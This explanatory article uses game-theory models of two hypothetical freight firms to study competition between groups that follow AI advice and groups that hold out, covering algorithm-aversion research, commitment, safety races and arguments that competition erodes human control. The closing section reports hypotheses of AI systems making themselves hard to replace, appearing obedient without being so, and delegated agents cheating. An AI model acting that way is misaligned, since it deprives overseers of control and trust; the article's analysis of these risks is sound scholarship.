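# Competition between groups that follow AI advice and groups that do not

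## What it means for a group to follow AI advice

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a course of action to a person or institution, which may accept or reject the recommendation. Most such systems are sold to anyone who pays, so two rivals can easily have the same one. They cannot buy the willingness to follow its recommendations, and companies, ministries and armies differ a good deal in how willing they are.

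A follower is a group that acts on AI recommendations as a rule, including those it cannot check. A holdout has access to the same advice but keeps to its own judgement. For example, two hypothetical freight companies, Northway and Calder, run similar lorries on the same roads and pay for the same AI system, which recommends prices, routes and contracts to bid for. The system recommends that each company give up its largest customer. Northway is a follower, so its directors drop the customer even though they cannot follow all of the reasoning. Calder is a holdout, and its directors read the same advice but keep their customer because they have dealt with it for twenty years.

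No whole society has yet followed AI advice in this sense. The evidence comes from firms, game players and laboratory subjects, so any conclusion about countries is an extrapolation.

### Access, adherence and delegation

The two companies have equal access to the advice but differ in adherence, the share of an adviser's recommendations that a person or group acts on. If the system makes 100 recommendations in a month and Northway acts on 95 while Calder acts on 20, Northway's adherence is 95% and Calder's is 20%. Delegation means letting the AI system act without a human decision on each case. Northway delegates pricing if the system changes prices overnight and customers see the new prices before any employee does.

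The phrase "using AI" covers access to AI, adherence to its advice and delegation of decisions to it. A count of firms that pay for an AI system measures access, not how often managers follow its recommendations. High adherence does not imply delegation either. Calder could let software route its lorries around traffic jams without anyone approving the turns, yet reject nearly all AI advice about contracts. Northway could follow every recommendation but have a manager sign each one. If the manager always signs, the signature does not change what the company does. It only gives someone a chance to refuse, and people disagree sharply about how much that chance matters.

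Adherence has two parts, how often a person consults an AI assistant and how much weight they then give its answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) represents each with a separate number in a mathematical model. If Calder's staff consult the system in half of all cases and then move 40% of the way towards its answer, their decisions move about a fifth of the way towards its answers on average.

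The model also gives a rule for the weight. Someone starts with an estimate *m*, receives a recommendation *s*, and settles on

(*m* + *r* × *s*) / (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the person's uncertainty about their own estimate divided by the error they expect in the advice (both as variances). Suppose Calder's pricing manager thinks a job is worth £1,000 and the system recommends £1,300. With *r* = 1 the manager charges £1,150. With *r* = ¼ the price is £1,060, and with *r* = 9 it is £1,270. A low *r* can come from a poor opinion of the adviser or from a high opinion of oneself, so a group can hold out without distrusting AI at all.

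Counting accepted recommendations can overstate how far a group follows advice, because some of them recommend what the group was going to do anyway. Psychologists avoid this problem by recording a person's first judgement before showing them the advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) uses a measure called weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first judgement divided by the distance between that judgement and the advice. A score of 0% means that the person ignored the advice, and 100% means that they adopted it. A manager who starts at £1,000, is advised £1,300 and settles on £1,150 scores 50%.

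Few workplaces follow all AI advice or none of it. Liu and Sinchaisri cite studies of warehouses, fashion pricing, radiology and shop managers' ordering in which people follow algorithmic recommendations only in part, and more in some circumstances than in others.

### Why some groups follow and others hold out

People give up on a machine faster than they give up on each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted from application files how well real business students had done. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made predictions. Some participants began with 15 practice rounds, in which they saw the results of the model's forecasts, their own, or both, while a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the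 model's would determine their bonus for the next ten rounds.

The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every condition. The humans made 15 to 29% more error on the student task and 90 to 97% more on a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts and results chose it less often than those who had not. People who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Seeing a human make mistakes, often larger ones, did not make people significantly less willing to choose the human.

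In the student task, one choice covered all ten rounds, so participants could not accept the model's forecast for one student and overrule it for the next. That choice is closer to delegation than to adherence, and some of those who refused might have accepted advice case by case. Still, the mechanism would matter to Calder. A company that follows its adviser once, loses money and then rejects its advice for years may be reacting to one visible error and ignoring a better record overall. Firms differed in their use of algorithms long before chatbots. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey by Sanders and Manrodt of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting at all.

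Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and were then given an estimate of 163 pounds. Those who believed the estimate came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the outcome of a similar experiment expected the opposite.

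The two sets of findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants saw no record of the algorithm's errors, and in Dietvorst's studies, too, people who saw no such record either favoured the model or were about evenly split. Trust seems to start fairly high and fall once people see mistakes. It also depends on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Even people who are willing to take an algorithm's advice follow it only partly. When the advice averaged the guesses of 314 people, participants moved about a third of the way towards it, although adopting it almost entirely would have been more accurate.

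One of these experiments closely resembles the case of Northway and Calder. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals, most of whom worked on national security for the US government. The questions included whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, which seems to reflect confidence in themselves more than distrust of machines. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

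The evidence for this is limited. The accuracy comparison rests on three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The two samples also differed in much besides experience. For example, nearly all the professionals were men. But if the pattern is real, the institutions with the most experienced staff may be the least likely to follow AI advice.

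Groups also put pressure on their members that a person alone with a machine would not feel. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) gave 1,445 online workers simple image-classification tasks, which people could do perfectly without help, and supplied some wrong AI recommendations. A substantial share of the workers followed the wrong advice, partly because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI. Liel and Zalmanson trace this discomfort to the legitimacy that algorithms have in social and working life. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious consequences outside the task.

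An employer who buys a system, endorses it and asks staff to justify every departure from its advice would presumably add to that discomfort. This is a modest extrapolation from people sorting pictures online. So a group can follow an AI's advice closely even when few of its members privately trust it.

Willingness to trust AI also varies by country. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, which the survey defined as relying on their output and sharing information with them. The figure was 79% in Nigeria, 41% in Poland, and between 25 and 28% in Finland and Japan. Emerging economies averaged 57% and advanced ones 39%.

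In the 17 countries that the same team had surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67% by the end of 2024, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43%. In Japan, that willingness halved, from 43 to 21%. A survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026) found that most people in every Asia-Pacific market it covered use AI tools even though they do not always trust them, from 52% in Australia to 79% in China. China was also among the most trusting countries in the Melbourne survey. The two findings about China are compatible, because someone who relies on most AI answers and doubts a few would be counted in both.

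These national figures are a weak guide to how institutions behave, because they measure what people say they are willing to do. A Japanese bank or ministry can adopt a rule of following AI advice whatever the public thinks. The Melbourne survey was also online, and younger and university-educated people reported more trust, so it may overstate trust in countries where fewer people have internet access.

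Conversely, a holdout's staff may quietly follow AI advice, as Calder's may be doing without its directors' knowledge. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, over half avoided revealing when they used it, and two in three had relied on its output without evaluating it.

### Payoffs, best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

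Whether Calder can safely hold out depends on what Northway does, and vice versa. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on each other in this way, and a simpler example can introduce its terms. Two shops on the same street are deciding whether to open on Sundays. A player's payoff is what it ends up with, measured in whatever matters to it, here thousands of pounds a week. If both shops stay closed on Sundays, each earns 10. If only one opens, it earns 12 and the other drops to 6, because customers switch shops. If both open, the customers spread out again but both shops pay Sunday wages, so each earns 8.

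A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the rival shop is closed, opening earns 12 and staying closed earns 10. If the rival is open, opening earns 8 and staying closed earns 6. Opening is the best response in both cases. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is making a best response, so no player gains by changing their choice alone. In this equilibrium, both shops open and earn 8 each, which is less than the 10 each earned when both were closed on Sundays.

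This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by making one choice whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had made it. A small change in the numbers can turn it into an assurance game. If the lone opener earned only 9, neither shop would have a reason to open as long as it expected the other to stay closed. The game would then have two equilibria, one with both shops closed and one with both open. A believable promise may be enough to keep both shops closed on Sundays in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each shop gains by breaking the promise if the other keeps it.

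The example also shows the difference between doing well and doing better than a rival. The shop that opens alone earns 2 more than before, but it is now 6 ahead of its neighbour. An owner who wants a living cares about the 2, while one who wants the neighbour's premises cares about the 6. Northway likewise has its own gain, which is what following advice is worth to it whatever Calder does, and its competitive edge, which is what it takes from Calder because Calder holds out. Fuel saved by better routes is part of its own gain and takes nothing from Calder, but a contract won by underbidding Calder is part of its edge. Two hospitals in different cities would care almost entirely about their own gain, while two armies facing each other across a border would care mostly about the edge.

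People disagree about three questions when they compare followers and holdouts. The first is whether following gives an advantage, or whether the holdout's own knowledge and its freedom from the adviser's mistakes make up the difference. The second is whether a rival must respond to any advantage by following too, or can accept being somewhat behind, as many firms do for decades. The third is whether the follower stays in charge. Northway's gains are its own only while its directors still decide the company's goals, and a board that acts on recommendations it cannot check might lose that ability without noticing.

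## The game between a group that follows AI advice and one that does not

Northway and Calder can each follow the system's recommendations or hold out, which gives four possible outcomes. A small model can assign a payoff to each outcome using a group's own gain, *g*, its competitive edge over a holdout, *E*, and what it gives up by following, *c*, such as control, skill and safety from the adviser's hidden errors. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

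### The four payoffs

Suppose the two companies divide a market worth 100. If both hold out, each gets 50. If only Northway follows the advice, it saves 5 on fuel and empty journeys (*g* = 5), wins contracts worth 20 from Calder (*E* = 20) and bears a cost of 15 (*c* = 15). Northway ends with 50 + 20 + 5 − 15 = 60, and Calder ends with 30. If both follow, each saves 5 and bears the cost of 15, but neither takes contracts from the other because they bid equally well. Each ends with 40. The table lists Northway's payoff first.

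| | Calder holds out | Calder follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Northway holds out** | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| **Northway follows** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

If Calder holds out, Northway gets 60 by following and 50 by holding out. If Calder follows, Northway gets 40 by following and 30 by holding out. Northway gets 10 more by following in both cases, and the same is true for Calder. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both follow and get 40 each, though they would get 50 each if both held out.

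The same reasoning works with letters. When Calder holds out, following changes Northway's payoff from 50 to 50 + *E* + *g* − *c*. When Calder follows, it changes Northway's payoff from 50 − *E* to 50 + *g* − *c*. The difference is *E* + *g* − *c* each time, so following pays whatever the rival does if *c* is less than *g* + *E*. Two followers each end with 50 + *g* − *c*, which is worse than mutual restraint if *c* is more than *g*. The dilemma therefore exists when

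*g* < *c* < *g* + *E*,

or, with these numbers, when the cost of following lies between 5 and 25.

Below that range there is no dilemma, because following is good for everyone. If *c* were 3, two followers would have 52 each. Above the range nobody follows, because even a lone follower loses. At *c* = 30 it would end with 45. Someone who estimates *c* at 3 and someone who estimates it at 15 would both advise Northway to follow, but they would disagree about whether the two companies will be better off once Calder follows too than if neither had followed.

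The range is exactly *E* wide, so the stronger the rivalry, the more harm a group will accept to avoid being the only one that doesn't follow the advice. For two hospitals in different cities, the range is almost zero. For two armies, *E* might be 60, and each would then follow an adviser that caused it 50 or 60 points of harm.

All this assumes that the directors know *c*, which is the hardest of the three to observe. Fuel savings appear in the monthly accounts, but a company may not discover that its planners have forgotten how to plan until the system fails. If the true cost is 30 but both boards believe it is 15, both follow and end with 25 each. This is a mistake rather than a dilemma, because following would have been a bad choice even for a company willing to harm its rival. Better information would correct the mistake, but it would not help two companies that both know the cost is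 15.

The choice between following and holding out also leaves out partial adherence, which can take any value between 0 and 100%. If gain, edge and cost all rise in proportion to adherence, every extra ten percentage points of adherence by Northway raises its payoff by 1 and lowers Calder's by 2, however much advice each company already follows. Neither company then has a reason to stop short of full adherence.

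A cost that starts low and climbs may be more realistic, because a company can safely accept advice about routes but risks a lot by accepting advice about which businesses to leave. If the cost rises with the square of adherence, and still reaches 15 at full adherence, the two companies do best together when each follows about 17% of recommendations. Each then gets slightly more than 50, so a little following benefits both. When they compete, each follows about 83% and ends with about 44.

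### When the follower gains more or less than the holdout loses

So far, the amount Northway takes has equaled the amount Calder loses. In real competition, the two often differ. In the next examples, *g* − *c* stays at −10, so two followers still get 40 each, but the lone follower's gain from its rival's holding out can differ from the lone holdout's loss.

Suppose Northway uses the system to undercut Calder on every route. Calder loses 20 because it has to cut its own prices to keep its customers. Northway gains only 5, because its lower prices pass most of the benefit to customers. It ends with 50 + 5 − 10 = 45, less than the 50 it started with, so neither company wants to be the first to follow. But once one follows, the other gets 40 by following and only 30 by not following. This is an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which both companies follow and another in which neither does.

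Now suppose the system has found a gap in the market, such as overnight deliveries to small islands, with room for one company. If only Northway follows the advice, it gains 20 and ends with 60, while Calder loses only 5 and ends with 45. If Calder followed too, the two would compete away the profit and Calder would have 40, so its best response is to leave the islands to Northway. Only one company follows in this equilibrium, and it could be either. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

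Comparing the gain and the loss with the net cost of 10 is enough to identify the game.

| Lone follower's gain | Lone holdout's loss | Lone follower ends with | Lone holdout ends with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 30 | Both follow (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 5 | 20 | 45 | 30 | Both hold out or both follow (assurance game) |
| 20 | 5 | 60 | 45 | One follows and the other holds out (chicken) |
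| 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | Both hold out |

The conditions for restraint differ in each of these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 10 by breaking a promise to hold out, so it has little reason to keep the promise unless someone can punish the breach.

In the assurance game, a company wants to keep the promise as long as it is confident that its rival will keep it too. A company that follows is 10 better off than if it had held out when its rival also follows, but 5 worse off when its rival holds out. It therefore holds out only if it puts the chance that its rival will follow below one in three. It is hard to be that confident when neither company can see what the other is doing. A rumour that Calder has started to follow could be enough to make Northway follow, which would give Calder good reason to follow even if the rumour was false.

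In the game of chicken, the two companies have the most between them when only one follows the advice, with a total of 105 compared with 100 when neither does. Both would do better than under mutual restraint if they agreed on which one follows and that company compensated the other. A payment of 7 would leave the follower with 53 and the holdout with 52. Without such a deal, each has a reason to follow the advice first and make clear that it will not back down.

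### How a small advantage compounds

A payoff table describes one round of competition, but groups compete for decades and can reinvest what they earn. Suppose a follower and a holdout start at equal size, and the follower grows at 5% a year while the holdout grows at 3%. After one year the follower has 50.5% of their combined size, a difference few people would notice. Its share rises to about 60% after 20 years and about 72% after 50.

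After 50 years the holdout is more than four times its original size, while the follower is more than eleven times its own. The holdout has what it wanted if its goal was higher living standards, but it is worse off if it needs to match the army of a neighbour that now has two and a half times its resources.

The example assumes that the difference in growth lasts for 50 years, which is a strong assumption when both groups have access to the same advice. If the follower stops growing faster after ten years, perhaps because it has made all the easy improvements, the split stays at about 55:45. If the holdout instead starts to follow the advice in year 20 and also grows at 5% from then on, the split stays at 60:40. A holdout that is unsure about an adviser can therefore estimate how much of its share it would lose by waiting, and the loss is small for the first few years.

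The harm from following AI advice can compound as well. If the follower's staff lose a little skill each year, or if the group becomes more dependent on a system with a hidden flaw, its risk of a large loss may rise while it still grows at 5%. That risk would not appear in its growth figures until the loss occurred.

### Being bound to an agent's choices

Northway might gain from following its adviser even if the advice were no better than its directors' judgement. Its rival acts on what it expects Northway to do, and that expectation changes if the rival can see that Northway cannot overrule the adviser.

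The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1950s. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he treats bargaining as a situation in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each aware that the other is doing the same. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection of how he came to the subject, he quotes the central claim of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that was counting on its retreat must then decide whether to fight.

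A company can commit itself to a course of action by handing a decision to someone whose aims differ from its own. John Vickers showed in 1985 that this can be a firm's best choice whatever its rival does. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed this for firms whose owners care only about profit but hire managers to decide how much to produce. The owner chooses how much the manager's pay depends on profit and how much on sales. A manager paid partly for sales will produce more than one paid only for profit. The rival's manager knows this and produces less to avoid oversupplying the market.

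In one example, two firms have the same costs, and each unit sells for its cost plus a margin of 12 minus the firms' total output. If the rival makes *q* units, a profit-maximising firm makes (12 − *q*)/2 units. When both owners run their own firms, each firm makes 4 units. Total output is then 8, the margin is 4, and each firm earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Now one owner hires a manager and rewards sales so heavily that the manager acts as though each unit cost 3 less than it does. The manager makes 6 units. The other firm's best response is half of 12 − 6, or 3 units. Total output is 9 and the margin is 3, so the firm that delegated earns 18 and its rival earns 9. The manager had no information that the owner lacked, and the extra profit came entirely from the rival's decision to produce less.

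The rival's owner can do the same. When both owners delegate, and each sets the manager's pay with the other's in mind, each firm makes 4.8 units, the margin falls to 2.4 and each firm earns 11.52. Delegating is better for an owner whatever the rival does, since it earns 18 rather than 16 if the rival does not delegate and 11.52 rather than 9 if the rival does. Yet when both delegate, each earns less than the 16 it would earn if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma again for the owners, although customers benefit from more goods at lower prices.

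The effect depends on several conditions, most of which matter for AI. One is that the rival knows about the commitment. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, on the grounds that firms seldom change such contracts and managers would learn each other's incentives over time. If Northway's directors can quietly overrule the system whenever it becomes expensive to obey, Calder has no reason to give way. Requiring a manager to sign each recommendation weakens the commitment for the same reason, even if it is a useful safeguard. This kind of advantage therefore favours full delegation over high adherence.

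The result also depends on how the firms compete. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, a high price at one firm encourages the other to raise its price too. Fershtman and Judd found that owners would then reward managers for holding back on sales, and that both firms would charge more and earn more. Freight companies often compete in this way. If Northway and Calder each bound themselves to pricing software that was slow to cut prices, both would earn more and their customers would pay higher prices.

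In the model, the incentive to distort a manager's pay disappears as the number of firms grows, because no single rival responds much to one firm's commitment. Uncertainty also weakens the incentive when each firm's costs vary unpredictably and independently of its rival's, because an order to sell aggressively may suit the firm in some months and not in others. Commitment is therefore most useful to one of a few large rivals in a fairly predictable contest.

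Commitment has different effects in the three games between Northway and Calder. In chicken, the company that commits first gets 60 and its rival gets 45. In the assurance game, a company that visibly commits to not following the advice removes its rival's only reason for following it. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a commitment achieves nothing on its own, because if Northway commits to never following, Calder's best response is to follow and get 60.

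### Racing by cutting precautions

A group can also get ahead of its rivals by taking fewer precautions, and the resulting harm may spread beyond that group. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Its mathematics applies to any race with a large prize for finishing first, including one between firms that act on AI advice before checking it.

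Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and when *μ* is small, a team can win by taking risks.

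Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because a rival would have succeeded with probability *s* and the team minds this by *e*. Against this, the team has made a disaster slightly more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the two effects balance, which happens at

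*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives a number above 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. Enmity here is much like caring about one's lead over a rival as well as one's own gain, and the race is dangerous because the teams care so strongly about not losing to each other.

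More surprisingly, information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. If two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 2 know nothing about capabilities, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind must give up much of its caution to stay ahead. When enmity is low and risk-taking counts for more than skill, knowing only one's own capability can be more dangerous than knowing both, but the teams are never safer with information than without it.

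Armstrong and colleagues find danger in companies knowing how strong a rival is, whereas restraint in the assurance game depends on companies seeing what a rival is doing. An inspection that confirmed Calder was holding out might therefore help to maintain restraint. But if it also revealed how far Calder had fallen behind, Northway could learn exactly how much caution it could abandon.

In the race a disaster harms everyone, whereas in the simpler model Northway's payoff suffers only from Northway's own following. To add shared harm to the simpler model, suppose that 5 of the 15 points lost by following fall on the rival, for instance because a follower's accidents frighten customers away from the whole industry. Two followers still get 40 each. But following now improves a company's payoff by 15 instead of 10, because the rival bears part of the loss. When part of the harm falls on others,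 the pressure to follow increases even though following is no safer.

The race model has one winner and ends when someone wins, so it poorly describes two freight companies that will still be bidding against each other next year. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to models of AI development in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. They accept that development often gives successful firms a large relative advantage, but argue that most existing models focus on winner-takes-all races when several systems may continue to coexist, each with its own uses and prices. The formula is most relevant where a lead quickly becomes permanent, because in slower competition a cautious group can come second and try again.

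### How following spreads through a population

So far, Northway's directors have worked out their best response from a table. Evolutionary game theory doesn't assume that groups make this calculation. It studies a large population in which groups copy whatever seems to be working, so strategies that earn more become more common even if nobody understands why they earn more.

If companies are paired at random and face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower earns 10 more than a holdout on average, whatever the mix of the two. Following therefore spreads until every company does it, and the average payoff falls from 50 to 40. So even if evidence shows that followers outperform holdouts, following may have made the whole industry worse off.

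In the assurance game, following dies out if fewer than a third of groups initially follow and takes over if more than a third do. In chicken, the population settles at two-thirds followers and one-third holdouts, who earn the same on average. The holdouts don't need to be wise or stubborn to survive indefinitely, because holding out earns more than following whenever more than two-thirds of groups follow.

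Han and colleagues review several richer models in which people hand decisions to artificial agents. These models use the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which members of a group contribute towards a shared target and risk losing what they have kept if the group falls short. In experiments by Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), groups succeeded significantly more often when participants chose a ready-made agent to play for them, or programmed one, than when they played themselves. Han and colleagues again attribute this to commitment, because someone who has handed over the decision cannot lose their nerve halfway through or retaliate in anger against a member who gave too little. In a later experiment, participants who could revise their agents' programs still aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people who played directly.

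A model by Terrucha and colleagues (2024) offers a possible reason. It distinguishes between errors people make while playing and those they make when choosing or programming an agent. When people in the model can either delegate or play, choosing a ready-made agent is the most beneficial option in the long run. Han and colleagues call this explanation tentative and say that experiments still have to test the assumptions of such models.

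These agents were simple programs playing for members of one group with a shared goal. They did not have better knowledge of the world, and they were not helping one company beat another. The results support the idea that steadiness has a value separate from good advice, but they provide little evidence of how large *E* would be between rivals.

They also reveal drawbacks that a group's average success would hide. The gains in the collective-risk experiments were very unequally distributed, which may be why most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played themselves. In other experiments the review describes, Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people who delegated were more likely to cheat, and that they preferred an agent whose design let it cheat without an explicit instruction. A firm that delegates could therefore gain part of its advantage over competitors from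 cheating that its directors would have been ashamed to order.

There is also some evidence that a lone follower could do worse than a holdout. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated less with machines than with other people, and were keen to exploit machines they expected to cooperate. In an evolutionary model by Terrucha and colleagues, a population that could adapt became less cooperative when the artificial agents around it already seemed cooperative enough. If Calder learned that Northway's system always conceded a disputed contract to avoid a price war, Calder could dispute every contract. *E* would then be negative. At *E* = −10, with *g* and *c* unchanged, a lone follower ends with 30 and a holdout facing it ends with 60. A rival that can see the commitment will give way to an aggressive agent but may take more from an accommodating one. The advantage of being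 bound to an AI system's choices therefore depends heavily on the system and on how well the rival can predict it.

### Expected-utility agents against loss-averse people

A holdout might also lose to a follower because of how people weigh risks. People usually don't choose the option with the highest average payoff, as an AI system can. According to prospect theory, a model of choice developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. In a common version of the theory, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

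Loss aversion doesn't change the choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Relative to a reference point of 50, if Northway holds out, Calder gains 10 by following and nothing by holding out. If Northway follows, Calder loses 10 by following and 20 by holding out. Loss aversion makes both losses feel worse, but the loss of 20 still feels worse than the loss of 10, so Calder still follows.

Loss aversion can change a company's choice in chicken. If Calder maximises its average payoff, it will follow the advice when it thinks the chance that Northway will follow is below 67%. If Calder instead weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and we ignore the rest of prospect theory, the threshold drops to 47%. A loss-averse company would therefore back down more readily, and a rival could exploit that.

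*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) tested the effects of such differences in simulated games. The AI agents learned by trial and error which moves earned the highest average reward. The "learning humans" also learned by trial and error, but chose according to prospect theory. A third type, the "aware human", knew all the payoffs from the start. It chose the move that would serve it best if its opponent then gave its own best reply, and it never adapted to what the opponent actually did. Each pairing played for 50,000 steps, in one version without memory and in another with memory of the last two rounds. The simulations also varied how the humans set their reference points.

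In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly every pairing ended in mutual defection, as the reasoning above would suggest. The only exception was the learning humans, who in one setting kept cooperating about a tenth of the time against an aware human. Waldner and colleagues could not identify why.

The AI agents did worst in the stag hunt, an assurance game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Most pairings reached the better equilibrium, in which they catch the stag and each player gets 3. Without memory, two AI agents always hunted hares, worth 1 each, and with memory they switched between the two outcomes. Maximising one's own expected reward evidently does not guarantee reaching the equilibrium that both players prefer. But these agents were simple learning programs, and modern AI systems that can read a description of the game, or talk to each other, may behave differently.

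Loss aversion might have hurt the humans most in Chicken, but the results were mixed. Without memory, the learning humans outperformed the AI agents under two of the three ways of setting reference points, although they often wavered when they should have committed to a move. With memory, the AI had no clear advantage. The learning humans did worse in a coordination game in which each player prefers a different meeting place, and never outperformed a different type of opponent there. Waldner and colleagues conclude that the effect of human preferences on who wins is unclear, and present the model as an early framework for analysis, not a prediction of how people will behave.

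The aware human's refusal to adapt made a more consistent difference than whether a player was human or artificial. In chicken and in the coordination game, the aware human did better than learners of both types, because they gradually learned that it would not change and adapted to it. Two aware humans did very badly against each other. In the coordination game, each went to its own favourite place and earned nothing. In chicken, neither swerved, and each lost 10 in every round. In the quantity game that Fershtman and Judd analysed, two firms with equal costs also lose when both delegate, but each keeps 72% of its original profit. The losses when neither side gives way could be far greater in a trade war or a military crisis than for companies that produce too much.

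## The view that competition forces reliance on AI and erodes human control

In the prisoner's dilemma, Northway and Calder both end up following the advice, and each is 10 points worse off than if neither had. Many researchers who worry about AI expect companies, governments and armies to end up in much the same position. They think the groups' main loss will be control over their own decisions, and that past a certain point the groups will be unable to regain it.

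### The argument in five premises

Put as tightly as possible, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI advice becomes better and faster than human judgement in most of the decisions that determine whether a group succeeds.
2. Checking the advice takes time and skilled staff.
3. Groups that check less beat groups that check more.
4. The losers copy the winners or shrink.
5. Eventually no group can stop following the advice at a price it can bear.

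If all five are true, people lose control of their institutions without anyone choosing that outcome. This can happen even if no AI system deceives anyone or seeks power and every manager makes sensible decisions.

As AI gets faster, checking takes up a larger share of the time needed to do a job. If Calder's planners take a week to prepare a bid, an hour spent checking it hardly matters. If both companies' systems prepare a bid in a minute, a company that adds an hour's check takes about sixty times as long to answer customers as one that doesn't. So even when both companies use AI for everything, one can still gain an edge by dropping the check.

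But checking also catches mistakes, and this is the argument's weakest point. Suppose an hour's delay costs Northway £200 in lost business per bid, and one bid in 20 contains a £10,000 mistake that a check would catch. Checking then saves an average of £500 a bid, more than the delay costs, so the company that checks comes out ahead. If the system improves until only one bid in 100 contains such a mistake, checking saves only £100 a bid, and the company that skips it comes out ahead. A better adviser can therefore make checking look like a waste of money. Checking would still pay at that rate if each mistake cost more than £20,000, but a company that has never suffered a mistake of that size can't learn this from its accounts.

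Natural selection works on anything that varies, gets copied and succeeds or fails partly because of its traits. The habits of companies fit that description, and selection can act on them even if the losers don't understand why the winners win. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, applied the idea to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises his claim as being that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, that future AIs will probably be among them, and that human extinction may follow. A system that makes itself hard to replace may keep Northway as a customer for longer than one that teaches Northway's staff to manage without it. But selection can also favour obedient systems, since buyers may prefer them much as breeders preferred tame dogs. The selection argument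 therefore depends on what buyers reward, and on whether they can tell an obedient system from one that only looks obedient.

In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a related danger he called multipolar failure, a disaster that arises from many competing groups and systems with none in charge. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), in which companies automate to act faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. The automated companies eventually form a "production web" that can supply itself, and then have no commercial reason to protect people.

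This makes the competitive edge, *E*, grow with the number of followers. Calder would lose contracts to Northway, as well as customers whose software only deals with hauliers that reply within a second. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the future course of AI, has called the end of this process the obsolescence regime, in which people, companies and armies that refuse to rely on AI can no longer compete with those that do.

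### From being outpaced to being unable to leave

The view has supporters within the technology industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mostly about national security, also describes how control might erode. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

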